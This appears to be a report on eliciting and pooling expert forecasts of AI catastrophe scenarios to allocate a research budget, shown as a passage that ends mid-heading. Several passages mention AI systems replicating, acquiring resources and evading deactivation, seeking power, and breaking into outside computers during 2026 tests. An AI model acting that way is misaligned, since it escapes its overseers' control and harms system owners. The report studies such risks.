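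Language models can also help show which new evidence would matter. Adding ice-sheet observations made after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's sea-level medians by 11% to 28%. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that a change of this size is correct. But if a new safety test changed several models' answers on one scenario but not on the other scenarios, the foundation would know which question to put to its experts again.

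Organisers can also publish the models' forecasts without adding them to the experts' average, so readers can see where the two differ. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting companies side by side, and includes the AI systems' reasons.

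## When experts disagree and the question may never be settled

A panel can follow a good procedure and still split into two competent camps whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The foundation has to spend its $10 million long before any outcome could show which camp is right. In the meantime, it can find out why the camps disagree and which events in the next few years should change their minds.

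### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, after the two sides in its 2022 tournament had failed to persuade each other. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, usually with a moderator, to identify evidence that would change their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

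The 11 sceptics had all put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the size of the gap does not show how divided experts are in general.

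Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or world output was below $1 trillion a year. They debated on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where the two people on each call had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

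| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 250-fold to about 170-fold, but not only because of the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

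Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group did. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. But nobody has tried that, and some participants still felt misunderstood. The disagreement also went beyond whether a few people would survive. The groups' median probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years were 1% and 32%.

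Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely end with one side adopting the other's view either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to tell whether an indicator is worth asking about

An indicator question asks about an event that people will be able to check fairly soon and that would change someone's estimate of a more distant risk. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

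0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 6% + 4% = 10%

This has to equal her present estimate. If it came to 12%, she would already have reason to think the risk higher than 10%, and she should revise one of her numbers. Organisers therefore need to ask for only three of the four numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their estimate if the event happened and calculated the other one.

The question's usefulness can be measured by how much the answer lowers the adviser's expected Brier score. Her expected score is now 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Learning whether the sign appeared would lower it to 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.08. An infallible oracle would lower it to zero, so the question removes 0.01 of a possible 0.09, or about 11% of her uncertainty.

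Rosenberg and colleagues make the same comparison with the logarithmic score, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Uncertainty about an event with probability p is then

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

In the example, it falls by 14%, from 0.325 to 0.2 × 0.611 + 0.8 × 0.199 = 0.281. They call this expected fall the question's value of information.

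A question about an alarming event can have a low value of information. A sceptic might put the risk at 0.1% and be willing to raise it to 1% if a warning sign appeared, but give the sign only a 1% chance of appearing. Learning whether it appears would remove about 2% of her uncertainty. To be consistent, she also can't give more than a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A confident sceptic should not expect to change her mind much, however good the questions are.

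A funder also wants to know whether an indicator would change the scenario shares. An indicator that doubled the risk from every scenario would leave them unchanged. But suppose that in the first example the other scenarios add up to 10% and the warning sign has no bearing on them. Misalignment's share is then 50% now, 75% if the sign appears (30/40) and 33% if it doesn't (5/15). The average of the last two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 42% rather than 50%, although the adviser has made no mistake. The shares are fractions of different totals, so organisers should check the probabilities for consistency instead.

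### The questions that mattered most

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for indicators and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The table lists some of the most informative questions, all with a 2030 deadline. Before they considered any of these events, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
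|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |

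For both groups, the most informative question was whether the people they already trusted would change their minds. Learning whether alignment researchers, who study how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, had changed their minds would probably widen the gap between the groups. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would ignore the result, while the concerned group would become more worried if the researchers had not changed their minds, which both groups thought more likely.

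Some popular topics were useless as indicators. The median member of each group would not change their risk estimate at all based on whether US economic growth averages 4% until 2030, or whether the government requires tests of AI systems before their release. Participants also disagreed about what much faster growth would mean. If world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of them would raise their risk estimates, eight would lower them and four would not change them. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

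The METR question did the most to narrow the disagreement between the groups, and was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Yet for the median pair, whose estimates were 0.2% and 22.9%, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Most of that would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if METR had found nothing by 2030.

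Even one point may be an overestimate. The concerned member of that pair gave the event a 31.5% chance, the sceptic gave it 15%, and the organisers used 22%. With the concerned participant's 31.5%, the gap in percentage points should on average stay the same, because her expected future estimate equals her present one, as the worked example shows.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the questions explained so little. Events before 2030 may be weak evidence about the following seven decades, and better questions may exist. The researchers also asked about one event at a time, so they don't know how people would react to several surprises together.

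### What the two groups still disagreed about

The groups agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very poor within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But they disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it never would.

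The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly, and robots to lag behind software. They distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. The concerned group's reasoning started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and remove obstacles, including people.

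For dividing a budget, the most useful results are the median estimates for different routes to extinction by 2100:

| Route to extinction | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |

If we treat these three as the whole risk, misuse makes up 50% of it for the sceptics and 3% for the concerned group. These shares are rough because they come from medians. Still, the disagreement is mostly about misalignment, and the two groups would divide a budget differently even if they agreed on the total risk.

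### Conditional trees

A conditional tree arranges several indicators in sequence. It starts with a near-term question and then asks a later one separately for each answer to the first. Suppose the adviser from the worked example adds a second warning sign, due by 2050. She gives it a 50% chance if the first sign appeared and 10% if it did not:

| First sign, by 2030 | Second sign, by 2050 | Chance of this path | Her estimate of the risk |
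|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10% | 50% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 23% |
| No | No | 72% | 3% |

The average is still 10%. The two questions together remove 23% of her uncertainty by the Brier measure, compared with 11% for the first alone. Each further question doubles the number of paths, so organisers have to choose the most informative questions.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find questions whose answers would change people's estimates of AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each for plausible events that would considerably change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how the outcome would change their own estimates, and the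 organisers ranked the questions by value of information.

They compared 13 of the interview questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For deadlines between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but it was not statistically significant. The best interview question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

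The platforms' questions were a weak comparison, because platforms don't choose questions for what the answers would reveal about extinction. There were also only eight judges, most of them sceptical, and they worked quickly. The questions don't start to settle until 2030, so nobody will know before then whether people update as they said they would. The experts' tree is also a composite. Different experts answered different questions, so the organisers multiplied the group's average risk of 17% by the average factor for each event. McCaslin and colleagues consider the full process too laborious for most purposes and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview.

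### Reciprocal scoring

Indicators don't help with questions on which little evidence will arrive. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes another way to make forecasters take such questions seriously. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same. The 2022 tournament used this method for dates after 2030.

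Rewarding forecasters for agreeing favours careful answers only if they expect one of them to do the serious work. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all give any one of these answers, nobody gains by switching alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, and that it leads to 500 million, only that answer is a safe choice.

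Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The answers would be known by the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third was only entered in a lottery.

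| Group | Median error of central estimates | Median error of full distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |

The figures are in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better. Reciprocal scoring clearly beat the lottery on both measures. It matched ordinary scoring on central estimates (p = 0.40) but did slightly worse on full distributions (p = 0.03).

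In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted US deaths from Covid-19 under various hypothetical policies, so their forecasts could not be checked against outcomes. The forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues think the forecasters' ranking of the policies looks sound in hindsight. But the convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method rewards forecasters for agreeing.

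The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it can reward agreement on a shared error. Suppose a forecaster believes a risk is 1% but expects the other group's median to be 5%. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 5%. If she wants equally to be close to her own belief and to the expected median, and penalises the squared distance from each, she should report 3%. If everyone in both groups cared only about the prize, they could all privately believe 1%, expect the others to say 5%, and report 5%.

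Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have been well calibrated, so their peers have no reason to expect a bias. But those records don't cover events like an AI catastrophe. Karger and colleagues also consider a forecaster who is tempted to ignore the other group because it may have missed something the forecaster knows. They suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help with an assumption that everyone shares.

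The first experiment could not test this objection, because the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were competing for accuracy on real outcomes. For AI catastrophe, neither group's answers would be scored against real outcomes. The experiment is still good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people work harder.

When two camps disagree, the result depends on which camp's estimates participants are paid to match. Sceptics paid to match the concerned group would report a figure near 20%, and concerned participants paid to match the sceptics would report one near 0.1%. The foundation could still use the method to test whether each camp understands the other well enough to predict its numbers, as long as it does not treat those predictions as estimates of the risk.

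### Indicators for each scenario and the incidents of 2026

The indicators that forecasters registered before 2026 cover the foundation's three scenarios unevenly, with the most on misalignment. Besides the METR question, McCaslin and colleagues ask whether by 2050 developers will have to disable an expensive AI system because it sought power, for instance by taking over financial accounts or spreading copies of itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025, which tracked signs that AI is automating AI research. Such automation could lead to a surge in capabilities.

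The questions about misuse include whether pathogens capable of causing extinction will be feasible by 2030, and whether superforecasters will by then be at least 90% sure that some technology with that capability will exist by 2100. These questions are about what attackers could do, not whether anyone would try. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) covers the biological part of this scenario.

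Power concentration has the weakest coverage among the top-ranked questions. The closest question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. That could happen because a government was using AI to hold on to power or because the AI was acting on its own, so a yes would not show which scenario had become more likely. Coverage is weak because the two studies defined catastrophe as extinction or collapse. A permanent dictatorship over billions of living people is neither, so a sign of one would count for little in their rankings.

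The public has been able to forecast some of these questions since August 2024, when Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened with ten of them.

In 2026, AI developers reported that their systems had broken into real outside computers during security tests. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) is one such report. It is unclear whether such incidents changed how any expert divides the risk among scenarios. Finding out would require asking the same people about the same scenarios before and after. The Delphi panel of 272 experts finished in November 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey ended in June, so neither can measure the effect of later reports.

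A break-in does not settle the METR question either, because that requires METR or a similar body to conclude that AI systems can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Even a clear positive finding might not bring people's views closer. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who thinks dangerous AI unlikely may imagine a harmless case that barely meets the criteria, while someone who expects danger imagines an alarming one. A few concerned participants said that a positive finding would reassure them, because it would show that the tests work.

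The foundation can limit arguments about what an incident means by asking its advisers beforehand how likely such an incident would be in each scenario. Suppose an adviser puts misalignment at 3% and the other two scenarios at 1% each, so that misalignment makes up 60% of the total. She writes down that a serious break-in has a 50% chance of happening within a year if the world is heading for a misalignment catastrophe, and a 40% chance if it is not. If one happens, her estimate for misalignment should rise only to 3.7%, and its share of the total to 65%. If she had instead written 50% and 5%, the same break-in should raise those figures to 24% and 94%.

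## Combining judgements and stating ignorance

After every round of questions and discussion, the foundation's experts may still give different shares. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one set by a stated rule. Suppose the panel consists of an alignment researcher, a biosecurity specialist and a historian of coups, and each sees most of the danger in their own subject:

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Total |
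|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Biosecurity specialist | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Historian of coups | 10% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 31% | 37% | 31% | 100% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three answers. This gives 0.241 for misalignment (from 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1), 0.288 for misuse and 0.241 for power concentration. Dividing each by their sum, 0.770, brings the total to 100%. Misuse scores highest because nobody gave it less than 20%, while each of the other scenarios got 10% from someone.

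The medians add up to only 60%. Each scenario has one strong supporter, and the median doesn't depend on how far that person's answer is above the others. The medians in the 2020 survey of scenario shares added up to less than 100% for the same reason. Rescaling the medians here to add up to 100% gives each scenario a third.

All three rules make the experts look nearly indifferent between the scenarios, although each expert gives one scenario at least 60%. Three people who all answered "a third each" would produce the same arithmetic mean. Organisers should therefore publish every member's full set of shares next to any pooled result. A separate chart of answers for each scenario is not enough, because readers couldn't see which answers came from the same person.

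### The arithmetic mean

Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the arithmetic mean is defensible as a fair compromise but not as the best use of the group's information. When there are more than two possibilities, a weighted arithmetic mean is the only pooling method that meets two requirements. First, if all members give the same probabilities, the pooled probabilities should be the same as theirs. Second, the pooled probability of a scenario should depend only on the probabilities members gave that scenario.

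The second requirement means that nobody can change a scenario's pooled share by rearranging the rest of the list afterwards. If the organisers merge misalignment and power concentration into one item once the answers are in, the arithmetic mean for misuse stays at 33%. The geometric mean for misuse falls from 37% to 31%, although nobody has changed their mind. (Neither rule removes partition dependence, which affects the answers themselves.)

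Each member must also have the same weight for every scenario, because weights that vary by scenario can produce pooled shares that don't add up to 100%. Suppose the biosecurity specialist gets more weight on misuse and the historian more on power concentration. If each expert gets a weight of 60% on their own subject and 20% on the other two, the pooled shares are 48%, 44% and 48%, or 140% in total. The same rule applies to weights based on tested performance.

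### The geometric mean

An advantage of the geometric mean, also called logarithmic pooling, is that it gives the same result whether the experts' shares are combined before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a report appears that is twice as likely if the coming catastrophe is misalignment as if it is either of the others. If the organisers take the arithmetic mean of the experts' shares and then update it, misalignment rises from 33% to 50%. If each expert updates first and the organisers then take the arithmetic mean, it rises only to 45%. The geometric mean gives 48% in either order.

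Dietrich and List value this property, known as external Bayesianity, because without it someone could influence the result by choosing when to release the news. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* notes that the only formula with both this property and the arithmetic mean's consistency when items are merged is one that adopts a single expert's answers and ignores everyone else's. It also cites statisticians who doubt that this matters, since a group need not reason like a person.

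Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, give another reason not to insist on external Bayesianity. An expert who thought the news likely has shown better judgement than one who thought it unlikely, and arguably deserves more weight once it arrives. Averaging first and updating afterwards gives that expert more weight automatically. In the example, it is equivalent to letting everyone update and then averaging with weights of 42.5% for the alignment researcher, 30% for the biosecurity specialist and 27.5% for the historian.

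The choice also depends on where the experts got their information. Dietrich and List recommend the geometric mean when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. When each expert has separate information, they recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking a root, which would give 27%, 46% and 27% here. If several experts start from a low probability and each finds different evidence that raises it to 90%, their combined evidence supports a probability above 90%. Experts on AI risk mostly read the same papers, so the geometric mean suits their probabilities better than multiplication.

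The right way to combine experts' estimates also depends on why they differ. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%. If one of them understands the world correctly and nobody knows which, the right figure is the arithmetic mean, about 5%. If the true figure is 1% and they made opposite tenfold errors in estimating it, the geometric mean recovers it. The sceptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk disagreed about how the world works, so the arithmetic mean seems to suit their estimates better. Their final medians were 0.12% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is 10% and the rescaled geometric mean is 1.7%, so the choice of rule changes the estimate of total risk sixfold.

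*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that the geometric mean typically beats the arithmetic mean on real data from questions with known answers, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. But the paper also reports that the arithmetic mean often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data.

The scoring rule can also guide the choice of pooling method. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a proof that every proper scoring rule has a matching pooling method, which guarantees the largest improvement over trusting an expert picked at random. The Brier score is matched with the arithmetic mean, and the logarithmic score with the geometric mean. Someone who prefers the logarithmic score for rare catastrophes therefore has a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

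### Medians, extreme answers and zeros

The median is most useful for a single quantity, such as the total risk, when a few answers may be careless or absurd. It works less well when a panel is split into two camps. After the adversarial collaboration, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried member of the other group put it at 2.4%. The median of all 22 estimates was therefore 2.2%, which was typical of neither group.

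The rules differ most when somebody gives a very low answer. In this table, the historian lowers misalignment's share and moves the difference to power concentration:

| Historian's share for misalignment | Arithmetic mean | Median, not rescaled | Geometric mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 20% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 20% | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| 0% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

With the geometric mean, a single zero makes a scenario's combined estimate zero, whatever everyone else thinks. If every scenario gets a zero from someone, the rule gives no answer. Even the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001%, which few people can judge, changes the result ninefold. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since it is almost the same whether the historian considers misalignment unlikely or practically impossible.

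Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Organisers who plan to use the geometric mean should ask such people whether they mean "impossible" or "too small to bother with". If they replace zeros with a small number, they should choose that number before seeing the answers and show how much the result depends on it.

### How far apart the estimates are

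Estimates of the total risk can differ by much larger factors than these shares do. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, reports that AI experts' answers about the chance of extinction within a few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. With such a range, the highest answers determine the arithmetic mean. A single answer of 1 in 10 on a panel of 30 puts the mean above 0.3%, whatever the other 29 people say.

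Titotal gives several reasons for the spread. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is above a few thousand and well below a billion, but has no comparable limits when guessing the probability of extinction. People also tend to confuse ignorance with a moderate probability. In one example, a man who knows little about volcanoes gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

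Even good data may not help much. Researchers have compiled the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the frequencies follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But that death toll is seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times lower.

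People also copy one another's estimates. If a prominent researcher says 5%, others may settle near that figure and make it the moderate view, as they might have done with 0.1%. No pooling rule can correct an error that everyone has copied, and close agreement within one community may only mean that its members have read the same estimate.

Titotal concludes that the estimates are too uncertain to be informative. This is more convincing for total risk than for shares, because an error that scales all the estimates equally does not change their shares. Asking the public for odds, with examples of rare events, instead of percentages cut their median estimate by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction from AI, but AI's share only moved from 40% to 50%. These shares are ratios of medians, and the shares of the foundation's three scenarios might move more.

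### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A probability of 25% can come from someone who has studied a risk thoroughly or from someone who knows almost nothing about it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that experts should report this difference. He proposes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I).

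His example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. The triplet [C, N, I] for rolling a star is therefore [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. "Belief" in a star, in the technical sense, is C, or 17%. Its "plausibility" is everything the evidence doesn't rule out, C + I, or 67%. Someone who assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones would put the probability at 33%.

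The terms come from a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It includes rules for combining several people's evidence. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If neither admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0], and one multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

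- Both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- In conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the 29% conflict and rescales the rest, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule, a later alternative, counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives catastrophe a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 3% + 29% = 32%.

The results change greatly if the experts are partly ignorant. In the middle rows of the table, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and turns the other 70% into ignorance. In the last row, the experts have no evidence against catastrophe at all, so the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance:

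| Ignorance | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| None | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| None | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |
| 70% each | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| 70% each | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| 70% each | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |
| 85% and 80% | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |

Belief therefore ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chose. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. His main, more modest recommendation is that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

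### Testing the combination rules

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into a joint figure of 4.2%. When neither expert states any ignorance, the rule is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and it treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so each expert's low answer counts as separate evidence against a catastrophe. But if both experts had started at 1% and independently found evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, combining that evidence by ordinary probability theory would give 81%. The rule gives 4.2% in either case, because the triplets don't record where the experts started.

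Dempster's rule also counts shared evidence repeatedly. If ten experts read the same report and each conclude that the risk is 15%, with no ignorance, the rule gives a combined risk of about 3 in 100 million. Lohn says his two main rules are meant for independent assessments. For experts who have read the same articles, he offers logarithmic pooling, which would leave the ten experts' figure at 15%.

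One of his arguments for logarithmic pooling is mistaken, though. He describes external Bayesianity as getting the same answer whichever experts one combines first, and says that averaging lacks this property. But if three experts give 15%, 20% and 40%, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 28.75%, and so does averaging each of the first two with the third and then averaging those results. The real difference, as shown earlier, is that averaging can give different answers depending on whether one updates before or after pooling, while logarithmic pooling gives the same answer either way.

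The conversion from triplets to probabilities is another weak point. Lohn divides C by C + N, so [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] becomes 0.001 / 0.004 = 25%. This assumes that what the expert doesn't know would divide in the same proportion as the little she does know. That is reasonable for the hidden sides of a die, but here 0.4% of the triplet determines the answer. If she swapped the first two numbers, the probability would rise to 75%. A footnote in Lohn's brief compares ignorance to a uniform prior, which starts from even odds. Splitting her ignorance equally between the two outcomes, as that suggests, gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%.

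The difference affects one of Lohn's suggestions. He shows that sceptics at 0.1% and worried experts at 25% could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried experts' [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. But splitting the ignorance equally turns the same triplets into 25% and 50%, which reduces a 250-fold disagreement to a twofold one. Asking both groups for the evidence against catastrophe is still a good idea, and it doesn't require a conversion.

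### Pearl's criticism

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990) raises a more basic objection to belief and plausibility. He argues that belief measures the chance that the evidence proves a claim, not the chance that the claim is true. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty, not how likely they are to be able to prove it, and a funder likewise wants to know how likely a catastrophe is.

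Pearl illustrates the problem with an example. Mary has made a sandwich with either ham or turkey, Peter will toss a coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50% whatever the filling. But his belief in winning is zero, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Mary tells him the filling, his belief rises to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey. A funder who followed belief in this way could pay for studies whose results make no difference.

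Pearl also denies that the gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. In one of his examples, one of three prisoners will be executed, and the first prisoner asks a guard to name one of the other two who will be released. If nobody knows how the guard chooses when both will be released, the first prisoner's probability of execution after the guard answers could be anything from 0 to 50%. Dempster's rule nevertheless gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 50%, leaving no gap between them, as if the probability were known precisely.

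In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer replies that the prisoners example is also a problem for ordinary probability unless one specifies how the guard decides what to reveal. He sees belief functions as a way to compare real evidence to the testimony of a partly reliable witness. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, that gives 80% support for guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of innocence. This describes testimony sensibly, but it doesn't answer Pearl's objection about decisions.

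Lohn quotes Pearl's praise of belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but leaves out Pearl's next point, that the available decision methods cannot use this richness. Pearl would convert the evidence into ordinary probabilities before making a decision. Under Pearl's method, the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is so uninformative that it should barely change people's initial probability, whether that was 50% or 1%.

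A budget still needs one set of weights. If misalignment has a belief of 10% and a plausibility of 70%, the foundation must decide how much of its $10 million to spend on it. The triplets can show where more research would help, but turning them into a budget requires a choice about how to treat ignorance, and the foundation should state that choice.

### Keeping a set of probabilities

The other main alternative to a single number is imprecise probability, which represents a group's opinion by a set of probability distributions. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a version that keeps every possible weighted average of the members' answers. For the three experts, this gives ranges of 10% to 70% for both misalignment and power concentration, and 20% to 60% for misuse. After the report that favours misalignment, the range for misalignment becomes 18% to 82%, whether the experts update before or after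 the organisers combine their answers. The ranges also stay consistent when items are merged, so this method has two properties that no rule for producing a single pooled distribution can have together.

However, the most extreme members determine the ranges, so adding experts can widen them but never narrow them. If the historian changed their 10% to zero, misalignment's range would start at zero, even on a panel of 50 where nobody else agreed. The ranges also don't show how many experts hold a given view.

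Organisers should publish each expert's full distribution, not just the ranges. A split of 50% for misalignment, 40% for misuse and 10% for power concentration fits within all three ranges, but no weighted average of the experts' answers produces it, because only the alignment researcher puts power concentration as low as 10%, and she gives misuse 20%. A foundation that saw only the ranges might plan for a combination of risks that matches neither any expert's view nor any compromise between them.

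## From probability shares to a budget

Suppose the foundation has settled on shares of 60% for misalignment and 20% each for misuse and power concentration. It still can't divide its $10 million, because the shares don't show how bad each catastrophe would be, how far funding could reduce each risk, or what other funders already pay for.

Severity is how bad a scenario would be compared with the others. Tractability is the fraction of a scenario's risk that a doubling of spending would remove, again compared with the others. With some new invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

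| | Share | Severity | Tractability | Product | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 50% |
| Misuse | 20 | 1 | 1.8 | 36 | 30% |
| Power concentration | 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 24 | 20% |

The advisers give power concentration a lower severity because they consider a permanent dictatorship less bad than extinction. The last column, w, is the product scaled to add up to 100%. (It has nothing to do with the equal-split weight in the discussion of scenario lists.)

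A twofold error in tractability distorts w as much as a twofold error in probability, yet panels usually spend their time on probability. In some fields, past progress helps in estimating tractability. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives the example of medical research whose funding grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase in funding then adds about 0.6 months to healthy life expectancy. Nobody can measure progress against AI catastrophes in this way, so their tractability is also a matter of judgement.

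### How returns determine the split

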